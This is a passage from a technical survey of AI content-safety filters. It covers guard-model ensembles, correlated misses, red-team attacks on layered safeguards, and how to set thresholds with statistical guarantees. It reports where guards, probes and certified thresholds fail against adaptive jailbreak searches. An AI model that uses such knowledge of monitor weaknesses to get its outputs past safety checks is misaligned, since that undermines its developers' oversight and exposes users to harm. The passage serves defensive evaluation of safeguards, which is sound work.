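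Ghosh and colleagues simulated the process on OpenAI's moderation dataset, using GPT-4 for the feedback. The system moved towards the best guard, as the theory predicts, but it could be slow to leave a guard that had done well early and then got worse. A guard that has made 100 fewer mistakes than another keeps the larger weight until that whole lead is gone. Adding random noise to the weights made switching faster. The method also needs a verdict from every guard and feedback on every text while it learns, so they propose short learning phases between long stretches in which only the current best guard runs. In a live filter, feedback on missed violations would be the hardest to get.

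Later ensembles tend to divide the work by subject. *JurEE not Judges* (2024) proposed an ensemble of small, specialised classifiers in place of one large judge. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, built RouteGuard, in which a router sends each conversation to any, or none, of five specialist guards with 0.6 billion parameters each. The guards cover AI agents, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. The system applies a veto rule, reporting every violation that any guard finds.

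A veto is right for specialists because a low score from the cybersecurity guard is no evidence that a text is free of hate speech. If one specialist gave 0.99 and the other four gave 0.01, the average would be only 0.21. The router limits the false positives a veto causes, because a specialist can't wrongly flag a harmless conversation it never receives. But a violation gets through if the router doesn't send it to any specialist.

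On familiar data, RouteGuard was only very slightly better than a single guard at simply classifying text as safe or unsafe. The table compares RouteGuard with the most accurate single guard that Mo and colleagues fine-tuned on the same training data.

| Test data | Measure | Best single guard | RouteGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | Accuracy, safe or unsafe | 89.17% | 89.21% |
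| New sources | Accuracy, safe or unsafe | 84.77% | 87.09% |
| New sources | F1 on unsafe items | 66.1 | 66.3 |
| New sources | F1 on the exact categories | 46.4 | 53.0 |

The first difference amounts to about two conversations in a test set of roughly 5,200. On new sources, RouteGuard was clearly more accurate, but its F1 on unsafe items barely changed, and its largest gain was in identifying the type of violation. That gain is more useful to a developer who handles categories differently than to one who only needs to block or release outputs. RouteGuard also depends heavily on its router. With a 0.6-billion-parameter router, its accuracy on familiar data was 86.3%, lower than the 87.4% of a single fine-tuned guard of that size.

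## Testing whether the scores fail on the same outputs

A second ensemble member improves a filter only by catching violations that the first one misses. If both tend to miss the same violations, the developer runs two scorers and gets little more protection than from one. The developer can check for this by running all the members on the same labelled outputs and counting how often they miss the same violations.

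### The joint miss rate

Suppose a filter blocks an output if either of two members flags it, so a violation gets through only if both miss it. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two miss rates. Write 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and let ρ be the correlation between the members' misses. Then

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ·√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Independent members would have a joint miss rate of *p*₁*p*₂, and the rest of the formula is the covariance of the misses. The formula is therefore exact for any two members scored on the same inputs. If two members each miss 10% of violations and are independent, they both miss 1% of violations. If the correlation ρ between their misses is 0.5, they both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%.

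A less accurate member can therefore be the better addition. Adding a second member that misses 30% of violations, independently of the first, reduces the joint miss rate to 3%. Adding one that misses only 10%, but whose misses correlate with the first member's at ρ = 0.5, reduces it only to 5.5%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that safety research should often favour techniques whose failures don't coincide with those of existing ones, even if they fail more often.

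The correlation can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. If one member misses 1% of violations and the other 10%, ρ can't exceed 0.30, even when the weaker member misses every violation that the stronger one misses. A low correlation between a strong member and a weak one may therefore be very little evidence that they fail on different outputs.

The same formula applies to false flags on permitted outputs, where overlap is useful because it lowers the combined rate. Two members that each flag 0.1% of permitted outputs together flag about 0.2% if they are independent, but only 0.15% if ρ is 0.5.

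### Diversity statistics

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compare ten statistics for how differently the members of an ensemble err. The pairwise ones all come from a table of four counts. For 1,000 violations and the two members with 10% miss rates and ρ at 0.5, the counts are:

| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 855 | 45 |
| A misses | 45 | 55 |

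Calling the counts *a* (both catch), *b* and *c* (only one catches) and *d* (both miss), with *N* as their total, the main pairwise statistics are:

| Statistic | Formula | These members | Independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation ρ | (*ad* − *bc*)/√((*a*+*b*)(*c*+*d*)(*a*+*c*)(*b*+*d*)) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Yule's *Q* | (*ad* − *bc*)/(*ad* + *bc*) | 0.92 | 0 |
| Disagreement | (*b* + *c*)/*N* | 0.09 | 0.18 |
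| Double fault | *d*/*N* | 0.055 | 0.01 |

*Q* and ρ differ here even though they describe the same two members, so a pair with a "dependence of 0.92" in one paper may be no worse than a pair with 0.50 in another. Other statistics cover the whole ensemble. One of these, the difficulty measure, is the variance across outputs of the share of members that get each output right. It is large when nearly all members get the same outputs wrong and all of them get the rest right.

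Kuncheva and Whitaker doubted that such statistics help much in building real ensembles. In their example, two members of a three-member majority vote are always right and one is always wrong. Replacing one of the good members with another that is always wrong makes the vote always wrong, but an entropy measure of diversity stays at its maximum. Tang, Suganthan and Yao add in *An analysis of diversity measures* (2006) that diversity has no generally accepted definition and that experiments comparing the measures usually gave confusing results. For a filter with a veto rule, the double-fault rate is the statistic to report, because it is the joint miss rate.

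Larger panels need a summary over all pairs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts the average correlation between *k* members' errors into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Some of these shared errors are surely reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen.

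### Members that see the same inputs

Engineers encountered this problem in the 1980s. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, describes an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote the same missile-defence program without consulting one another. Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of a million random tests. Yet several programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and some tests caused eight programs to fail. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

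*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports the closest recent test for filters. A set of 174 text-matching rules and four language-model judges each gave a verdict on 1,119 actions proposed by AI agents, such as deleting a database. Of these actions, 560 should have been blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the bad actions, and both missed the same 5.2%, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. By the formula above, ρ was about 0.43. The rules missed 13.4% of the bad actions, but only 1.3% were missed by both the rules and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

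Using judges from different companies hardly helped in that test. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling shop products, found somewhat more benefit, with an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges of the same model family and 0.34 between families. Errors were still correlated enough that its 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. In Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, errors also correlated most between models with similar algorithms. More accurate models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they agree more often on the same wrong answer.

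A member's own accuracy is a poor guide to how much it improves the ensemble. Yang extended the rules with a pack for cloud systems, which cut their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting escalations as misses). But the pack added nothing when the rules worked alongside a panel of three judges, because the judges already caught every bad action that the pack newly caught. Independence alone isn't enough either. On one of the three sets of actions, the rules missed 53%, so adding them to a judge would at best roughly halve its misses. Yang found no clear dependence between the rules and the judges in 560 cases, but could not establish that they were independent. Their misses overlapped much more on risky code collected by another team. None of these tests included anyone trying to evade the rules or the judges.

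### When an adversary adapts to the members

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested ensemble members against an adversary that adapted. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training, and repeated the tests on the more cautious Llama 2 7B. The safeguards were an 8-billion-parameter guard model, a probe on an early layer, a probe on a middle layer, a filter for improbable wording, a statistic for odd tokens, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and an aggregator that answers several altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote. An automated search tried to elicit 100 harmful behaviors listed in a public benchmark, with three independent runs (replicates) per safeguard.

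The paper separates three quantities that are easy to confuse.

| Quantity | How to measure it | What it tells a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Co-vulnerability | Attack each member separately and compare the behaviors that get through | Whether the same behaviors are reachable past each member |
| Co-failure | Give every member the same prompts | Whether members fail on the same input, as the joint-miss formula requires |
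| Stack failure | Attack all the members together | What the deployed system lets through |

Suppose an adversary gets past a probe on 80 of 100 behaviors and past a guard on the same 80, but none of the prompts it used gets past both. Co-vulnerability is then complete, but co-failure is zero. Stack failure could be close to 0% or close to 80%, depending on whether the adversary can find new prompts that get past both. If the stack's members run in sequence, one member may also change the next one's input.

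With no safeguard, two runs of the same search succeeded on much the same behaviors, with an average correlation of 0.620. Among the fifteen pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, the correlation ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five pairs exceeded 0.620, by at most 0.026, but the three estimates averaged to get 0.620 ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. So no pair was distinguishable from two runs with no safeguard. Without this comparison, a correlation of 0.6 would have looked like strong evidence that the safeguards shared a blind spot.

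On Vicuna, most of the correlation between the safeguards' failures arose because some behaviors were easier to elicit than others, whichever safeguard was in use. Adjusting for how often each behavior succeeded with no safeguard cut the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171, a 71% reduction. On Llama 2, the same adjustment removed only 34%. Some correlation remained on both models, so these results don't show that the safeguards are independent.

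**Co-failure.** Alotaibi and Ahmed then gave every safeguard the same 800 adversarial prompts and also ran Vicuna on them with no safeguard.

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked | Share that succeeded | Correlation with no safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.735 | |
| Improbable-wording filter | 0 | 0.735 | 1.000 |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 0.735 | 1.000 |
| Odd-token statistic | 7 | 0.728 | 0.981 |
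| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 0.711 | 0.942 |
| Refusal prompt | 0 | 0.713 | 0.645 |
| Aggregator | 0 | 0.570 | 0.440 |
| Guard model | 786 | 0.014 | 0.071 |

The wording filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1.000 because neither blocked anything. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, yet its correlation with the no-safeguard control was 0.965 because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

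In the separate attacks on Vicuna, the guard model cut the success rate from 0.74 to 0.03, the aggregator cut it only to 0.65, and the other five safeguards made no measurable difference. The guard was much less effective against a different automated adversary with about a thirtieth of the search budget, which succeeded in 19% of attempts with the guard and 22% with no safeguard.

Wherever the test could detect a difference, the stack's measured failure rates were higher than a developer might predict by counting only the behaviors on which every member failed when tested separately.

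| Stack on Vicuna | Predicted failure | Measured failure | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Six, without the guard | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Wording filter and odd-token statistic | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Both probes | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Odd-token statistic and aggregator | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

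None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The six-member stack did, but by less than predicted. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gaps to interactions between members, but random variation in the search could explain much of them. If two runs each succeed on 74% of behaviors, with a correlation of 0.62, both succeed on about 67%. Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore have a predicted failure rate of 0.67 and a measured rate of 0.74, which is almost exactly the result for the two probes. Under either explanation, attacking the members separately makes the stack look safer than it is.

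**False refusals.** The full stack refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, while Vicuna with no safeguard refused 8. Only 60 of the prompts were refused by at least one member on its own, and the stack refused 23 that no member had refused alone. The refusal prompt and the aggregator both change what the model generates, and together they caused these extra refusals. A filter that only scores finished outputs doesn't have this problem. With a veto rule and fixed thresholds, it flags exactly the outputs that at least one member flags. The 83% figure is therefore mainly relevant to developers whose safeguards alter the prompt or the generation.

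The study also covers only two target models, both small and from 2023, and takes all its harmful behaviors from one benchmark. The grader that judged whether attempts succeeded changed its label on 4.7% of repeated judgments, and agreement between two graders on Vicuna's answers was only fair to moderate (κ from 0.33 to 0.59). That noise can't explain the difference between 0.74 and 0.03, but it could hide small differences between pairs. The bigger problem is that several members hardly ever fired and the guard nearly always did, and correlations are not very informative for members that almost always give the same verdict.

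### Why a probe and a guard can still complement each other

These results differ from those of Cunningham and colleagues, whose probe and guard model together stopped more attacks than either alone. By itself, their probe did nearly as well as the guard model, while the probes on Vicuna blocked almost none of the adversarial prompts and so could add few that the other scores missed.

The combining rules also differed. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, a probe score just below the threshold has no effect. Cunningham and colleagues averaged logits, so such a score can still push a borderline output over the limit. They cite a lower rank correlation between scores as evidence that the members are complementary, but the correlation can be lower even if the members' yes-or-no decisions are wrong on the same outputs.

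A probe and a guard may well make different mistakes on a fixed collection of attacks, like the one Cunningham and colleagues used, and still share weaknesses that a determined attacker could find. People later attacked a complete system with a probe and a guard and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for an earlier system without a probe. The lower rate is encouraging, but the counts are too small to show that the probe caused it.

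Evidence from other studies is mixed. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, added activations to features visible from outside the model. With a false-positive limit of 5%, recall on new requests rose from 62% to 71%, still short of the 80% target. Activations alone also reached 71%, so the gain came from activations being a better signal rather than from combining the two. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) leaves open whether probes, besides saving compute, can detect anything that text monitors can't.

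### A test procedure

A developer can test a proposed ensemble as follows.

1. **Run the main model with no filter.** Use the same prompts for every member, label the outputs, and compute miss rates only on actual violations. This control keeps a member from getting credit for blocking prompts that the model would have refused anyway.

2. **Score every output with every member.** Set the thresholds on separate permitted outputs so that each member has the same false-positive rate, and check that each one catches some violations. Log the model version on every call. In Yang's test, the provider answered 50 of one judge's 112 batches with a different version from the one requested.

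3. **Count the joint misses.** With 1,000 violations and 10% miss rates, independence predicts 10 joint misses, and a count of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Decide beforehand whether an escalation counts as a catch. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of bad actions if it did and 9.8% if it didn't.

4. **Check how much of the overlap comes from hard cases.** Group the violations by how many of the other members miss them, shuffle each member's misses within the groups and recompute ρ. If the real ρ is clearly higher than the shuffled values, this measure of difficulty doesn't explain all of it. The answer depends on how the groups are made. Yang's estimates of the share due to difficulty ran from 32% to 62%. For the joint miss rate the cause doesn't matter, but a new member is less likely to help if the missed violations are hard for every kind of classifier.

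5. **Leave out one member at a time.** Reset the threshold each time so that the whole filter keeps the same false-positive rate, then count the extra misses. A member whose removal costs nothing is a candidate for dropping.

6. **Attack the assembled filter.** Have red-teamers or an automated adversary work against the complete system, and put the same effort into attacking the model with no filter. Repeat automated attacks at least three times. On Llama 2, Alotaibi and Ahmed's first two runs with no safeguard agreed at 0.504, higher than any pair of safeguards, but a third run lowered the average to 0.304, and eight pairs then exceeded it. Report which adversary produced the results, and run the harmless prompts through the assembled system too.

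## Choosing the threshold

Developers usually choose a filter's threshold in one of three ways. They can weigh the harm of a missed violation against the harm of a false block, set a limit on false blocks, or require a statistical guarantee on the miss rate. Each method requires different data, and they can produce very different thresholds from the same scores.

| Method | What the developer decides | What it needs |
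|---|---|---|
| Costs | How much worse a miss is than a false block | Probabilities calibrated to live traffic |
| Budget | The highest acceptable false-positive rate | A good ranking and a sample of ordinary traffic |
| Guarantee | The highest acceptable miss rate | Labelled violations that resemble future ones |

### Weighing the costs

Call the cost of blocking a permitted output c_FP and the cost of releasing a violation c_FN. If an output has a probability *p* of being a violation, blocking it costs (1 − *p*)·c_FP on average and releasing it costs *p*·c_FN. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

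*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false block. If a miss is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.001. Among outputs exactly at that threshold, the filter blocks 999 permitted ones for each violation it stops.

The rule uses the probability of a violation in live traffic, so a score calibrated on balanced data requires the prevalence correction first. The last column of the table shows the equivalent threshold for the uncorrected score if 0.01% of live outputs are violations.

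| A miss is as bad as | Threshold on the live probability | Threshold on a balanced score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 false blocks | 0.1 | 0.9991 |
| 99 false blocks | 0.01 | 0.990 |
| 999 false blocks | 0.001 | 0.909 |
| 9,999 false blocks | 0.0001 | 0.5 |

A developer who forgot the correction and applied 0.001 to the balanced score could block most ordinary traffic.

Even without that mistake, taking scores at face value is risky. Messoudi and Mansar tested a related rule on moderation, safety and document-filtering data. The rule released every item that scored below α. If the scores were calibrated, the share of released items that were bad would also stay below α. That share exceeded α in 42% of the 250 settings where they could measure it. In the worst case, 78% of the released items were bad when α was 5%. The rule could also be too strict. On one moderation dataset, with α at 15%, it released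 only 69% of harmless prompts using scores from Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for yes-or-no questions. A threshold chosen from labelled data released 97% and still kept the share of bad items within the 15% limit.

### Setting a false-positive budget

A developer who doesn't trust the probabilities can use the ranking alone. They score a large sample of ordinary outputs, sort the scores and set the threshold so that the filter flags the chosen share. If that share is 0.1% and the sample has 100,000 outputs, the threshold is the 100th highest score. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their thresholds this way, using WildChat conversations.

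The sample hardly needs labels, since the ten or so violations among 100,000 outputs can lower the false-positive rate only from 0.1% to 0.09%. But the sample has to be large, because only its highest scores affect the threshold. With 1,000 outputs, the highest score sets the threshold, and the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.003% to 0.37%. With 100,000, the range narrows to 0.08–0.12%.

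Setting the threshold by a false-block budget can produce a quite different filter from setting it by a cost ratio. One example is a single scorer with an AUC of 0.96 and bell-shaped scores, like the members in the earlier comparison of voting rules. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false block, this scorer should flag about 1.5% of permitted outputs, fifteen times the 0.1% budget. Keeping to the budget puts the threshold at a violation probability of about 1% in live traffic, which is right only if a miss is about 100 times as bad as a false block.

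### A guarantee on the miss rate

A false-positive budget doesn't limit how many violations the filter misses. Conformal risk control does, using labelled violations. Suppose a developer has *n* of them and sets the threshold so that exactly *k* score below it, with the next lowest score right at the threshold. The filter misses those *k*. If a new violation comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined ranking. The filter misses it if it lands in one of the lowest *k* + 1 places, so the chance of a miss is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1). The developer therefore picks the most permissive threshold for which

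(misses + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

If α is 1%, then with 99 labelled violations the filter may not miss any, because (0 + 1)/100 is already 1%. With 999 labelled violations, it may miss nine. With fewer than 99, the only way to satisfy the rule is to block everything.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the general theorem, which covers any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the filter gets stricter. The main condition is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the labelled violations and the new one is equally likely. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) adds that any trained model must stay fixed. A developer who retrains the guard or changes the ensemble's weights therefore has to choose the threshold again, using violations that were not used in the training.

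The guarantee averages over possible calibration samples as well as over new violations, so any one filter's true miss rate can be higher than the guaranteed rate. If a developer sets the threshold at the lowest of 99 calibration scores, the true miss rate will be above 1% about 37% of the time and above 3% about 5% of the time.

*Learn then Test* (2021) offers a stronger kind of guarantee. The developer fixes a list of thresholds in advance and tests them in order from strict to permissive, stopping at the first failure. A threshold passes if the probability of seeing so few misses would be at most δ, say 10%, if the true miss rate were α. The probability that at least one passing threshold has a true miss rate above α is then at most δ.

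| Labelled violations | Misses allowed by conformal risk control, α = 1% | Misses allowed by Learn then Test, α = 1%, δ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | No threshold can pass |
| 230 | 1 | 0 |
| 999 | 9 | 5 |

Neither guarantee holds against users who adapt. A user whose request is blocked can reword it and try again, so the successful attempts are not random draws from the developer's collection. Even if each attempt had only an independent 1% chance of getting through, a user who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can do better by learning from each refusal.

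Even without attackers, the guarantee may not hold for the violations that ordinary users cause. It covers violations like those used to set the threshold, and developers tend to use red-team or synthetic examples because finding 99 violations in random live traffic would mean reading about a million outputs.

The denominator of the rate also matters. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps, limits the number of harmful actions carried out as a share of all actions. If only 0.01% of a chatbot's outputs are violations, a filter that blocks nothing meets a 1% limit of this kind. A limit on the share of violations among released outputs, which Messoudi and Mansar used, has the same weakness. Controlling the miss rate is more useful when violations are rare.

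### Impossible and empty certificates

Sometimes no threshold can meet the target without blocking a lot. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives the minimum. Let μ be the share of all outputs that are bad and α the highest acceptable share among those released. Even if every blocked output is bad, the filter has to block at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

If 30% of the outputs in a stream of attacks are violations and the developer wants at most 1% among those released, the filter must block at least 29% of the stream. It will block more if it makes mistakes.

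Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target on tasks such as extracting names and answering questions. With error targets of 20% or less, the most successful of three statistical methods could certify only 80 of them. Models make errors on these tasks much more often than a chatbot violates policy, so the low count is mainly a warning for filters on traffic with many attacks.

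Messoudi and Mansar found many empty certificates too. They used Learn then Test in 282 settings and got no usable threshold in 129. With a 5% budget, the method found one for only 10 of 47 pairs of model and dataset. The certified thresholds exceeded the budget on test data in only 7.8% of cases. The more obvious approach is to pick the most permissive threshold that meets the budget on the labelled sample. That exceeded the budget on test data in 51.7% of cases, usually by a small margin. This is unsurprising, because a threshold that only just meets a budget on one sample has roughly an even chance of exceeding it on another.

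A certificate can also be less reliable than its stated error level suggests. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, distinguishes the share of attempts that produce a wrong certificate from the share of issued certificates that are wrong. If a procedure issues certificates in only 5% of attempts, all of them could be wrong and the procedure would still meet a 10% limit on wrong certificates per attempt. This is a concern for a developer who tests one filter after another until one passes.

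The certificate may also bound the guard model's estimate of risk rather than the actual rate of violations. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) proves an upper bound on the risk of a model's outputs, but defines risk as one minus the guard's probability of "safe". If the guard gives a policy-violating "food flavorings" recipe a 98% chance of being safe, the recipe's risk counts as 0.02. The bound can hold while the system releases any number of violations that the guard doesn't recognize.

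### How many labelled outputs it takes

A developer who has set a threshold should measure its false-positive rate on new permitted outputs. By the 3/*n* rule from earlier, showing that the rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 outputs if none are falsely flagged, and more with each false flag.

| False flags seen | Outputs needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Outputs needed to show a rate below 0.05% |
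|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 12,600 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 21,000 |

The smallest sample is often a poor choice because good filters can fail the test. A filter with a true false-flag rate of 0.02% has only a 30% chance of passing a test that allows no false flags on 6,000 outputs. With 21,000 outputs and up to five false flags allowed, its chance of passing rises to 75%. The developer should fix the sample size and the number of allowed flags before testing, since adding outputs until the result looks good invalidates the confidence level.

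By the same arithmetic, showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 labelled violations with none missed. Most developers will find it harder to collect enough violations than enough permitted outputs, which are plentiful.

### Two thresholds with a review band

A filter can use two thresholds. It releases outputs that score below the lower one, blocks those that score above the upper one and sends the rest for review.

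The cost rule extends to review. If a review costs *r* and the reviewer is always right, review has a lower expected cost than release when *p* > *r*/c_FN, and a lower expected cost than blocking when *p* < 1 − *r*/c_FP. If a false block costs 1, a miss costs 999 and a review costs 0.1, review has the lowest expected cost for *p* between about 0.0001 and 0.9. A higher review cost or a less accurate reviewer narrows this range, which disappears when a review costs about as much as a false block.

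*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested a review band on 970 prompts. 720 were harmful, and 250 were harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to choke an opponent in judo. Jev scored each prompt before it reached a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The filter blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more and let through those below 0.3. For prompts in between, the language model wrote an answer, and Jev then scored only the answer.

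| Filter | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Prompts needing review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| One threshold at 0.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Band from 0.3 to 0.9 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| One threshold at 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Band from 0.6 to 0.8, stricter review | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

A single threshold at 0.765 gives the same refusal rate as the original band, with fewer harmful answers and no reviews. Compared with a single threshold at 0.5, the original band seems to give far fewer refusals but a few more harmful answers. A retuned band does slightly better than the 0.765 threshold, answering about five fewer harmful prompts out of 720.

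Even that small gain may not be real, because Cognetti and Krishnamachari used the same prompts to choose these thresholds and to measure the gain. When they tuned on 60% of the prompts and tested on the other 40%, the best band had zero width, and both filters performed the same. Both refused 14% of harmless prompts, though they had been tuned to refuse at most 10%.

The reviewer was weak. A manual check found that six of the 13 answers it blocked were safe. It scored answers without the prompt, so it gave the answer to "Where can I find people to shoot?" a harm score of only 0.01. On harmful prompts, the study also counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a failure, although one of the researchers checked 40 such answers and found that six were safe. And because the band applied to scores for prompts, the results are weak evidence about how a band on output scores would perform with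 a better reviewer. They do show that a developer should compare a band with a single threshold at the same false-positive rate.

### Automated tuning

Filters have other settings besides thresholds, and software can search for good combinations. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) covers 48 combinations of four optional safety instructions and three filter modes. In 24 trials, Optuna, a standard search tool, found settings about as good as the best from an exhaustive search, in about an eighth of the time.

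The search minimized a weighted sum of successful malware requests (weight 0.4), successful jailbreaks (0.4), harmless prompts that led to flagged answers (0.1) and delay (0.1). Abdulkadir picked these weights by hand. The sum did not directly count harmless answers that the filter replaced with refusals. The "strict" mode was more lenient than the "mild" mode, because it replaced answers only if their harm score was at least 0.8, while the "mild" mode replaced those scoring at least 0.5.

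The measurements were also unreliable. Each test set had 50 prompts, and the search used only ten from each. The same classifier acted as filter and judge, so any violation it failed to recognize counted as a success. It still classified 44% of the final answers to malware prompts as harmful, even though the mild filter had replaced every answer that scored above 0.5. Perhaps it also flagged the replacement refusals.

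In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) added a guarantee to this kind of search. They worked with general-purpose language models that return only "block" or "allow", so they could adjust only the instructions. Their simpler method generates 20 versions of the instructions, tests them on labelled data and keeps those whose miss rate is demonstrably below α. From these, it picks the version that blocks the fewest harmless items.

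Testing 20 candidate thresholds at once takes more data than testing one. To keep the total chance of a wrong certificate at 10%, the chance for each candidate is limited to 0.5%. Certifying a 1% miss rate for a candidate with no misses then takes 528 labelled violations, compared with 230 if it were the only candidate.

The simpler method could not certify any version in 4 of 12 tests on prompt injection, even with loose miss limits of 10–30%. A second method, which uses the results to rewrite the instructions, produced a certified version in all 12. Its access to the test data is restricted so that the guarantee stays valid. For outputs, Jawad and colleagues tested only a 30% limit. On leaks of confidential instructions, the simpler method missed 21% of violations and blocked 22% of harmless answers, while the second missed 8% and blocked 40%. These error rates are far too high for a filter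 that blocks on its own.

The guarantee doesn't cover repeated attacks, but one guard certified for a 10% miss rate let through at most 7% of attacks even when the attacker had 100 tries at each. Guards from ordinary prompt optimizers let through up to 80%. However, the certified guard also blocked 42% of harmless inputs, which probably explains much of its resistance.

### Thresholds don't transfer between datasets

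A threshold that meets its false-positive target on one set of texts may miss it by a wide margin on another. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the threshold of each probe in their stack to block 1% of 805 general instructions. With the middle-layer probe in place, the system refused 26% of a different set of harmless prompts, written as counterparts to the harmful ones in a benchmark. Vicuna refused 8% of these prompts with no safeguard, so the probe added 18 percentage points.

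Moving the threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. At the same setting, the probe blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts but none of the 300 harmful prompts that an automated adversary had rewritten to evade it. A threshold low enough to catch those would have blocked even more of the harmless prompts.

The 26% isn't an estimate for ordinary traffic, because few users write prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. If 1% of permitted traffic consisted of such prompts and the probe blocked 18% of them, the overall false-positive rate would rise by 0.18 percentage points. That is still nearly twice a 0.1% budget, and the false positives would mostly affect people such as chemistry students and security researchers. It makes sense to measure the false-positive rate separately on ordinary traffic and on harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

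Certified thresholds have the same problem. When Kotte applied thresholds certified on one dataset to another, 14 of 16 transfers missed the error target. A standard method for adjusting the threshold during the transfer didn't fix the failures.

### Different thresholds for different harms

A single threshold for every kind of violation catches some kinds more often than others. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested guards on 100 harmful exchanges in each of 11 categories. Llama Guard 4 caught between 42% and 87% of harmful outputs, depending on the category, and OpenAI's moderation model caught between 38% and 95%. *Iris Content Guard* used one threshold for all categories and caught 87% of harmful requests for sexual content but only 75% of those about self-harm.

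An overall miss rate can hide failures in a rare category. If weapons make up 5% of violations, a filter that misses 1% of all violations could be missing 20% of those about weapons. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) makes the same argument about AI agents that send emails and payments. The fields that set where a message or payment goes made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% limit on hijacked fields overall would allow about 8% of these destination fields to be hijacked.

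Rahman and colleagues' remedy is a separate threshold and budget for each type of field, but it requires enough examples of every type. With *n* examples, the conformal rule can't certify a rate below 1/(*n* + 1). A 1% limit therefore needs at least 99 examples, and login credentials appeared at most 22 times in a calibration set, so the researchers grouped rare high-risk types together. A filter developer with a dozen examples of a rare violation would also have to group it with others or collect more examples.

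When any one category can block an output, the false positives from the separate thresholds add up, so each category needs a lower false-positive limit than the whole filter. Fixed thresholds can also miss harmful content. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) describes harmful posts on the social network that scored just below a category's threshold, and others that scored close to the maximum in categories for which the automatic moderator had no rule.

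The filter can also add up the expected losses across categories, which may lead it to block an output that passes each category's separate threshold. Suppose missing a weapons violation is as bad as 999 false blocks and missing an insult is as bad as 9. The separate thresholds are then 0.001 and 0.1. An output with a 0.0009 probability of being a weapons violation and a 0.02 probability of being an insult passes both. But if a false block counts as a loss of 1, releasing the output has an expected loss of 0.0009 × 999 + 0.02 × 9 ≈ 1.08, while blocking it has an expected loss of about 0.98, so the filter should block it.

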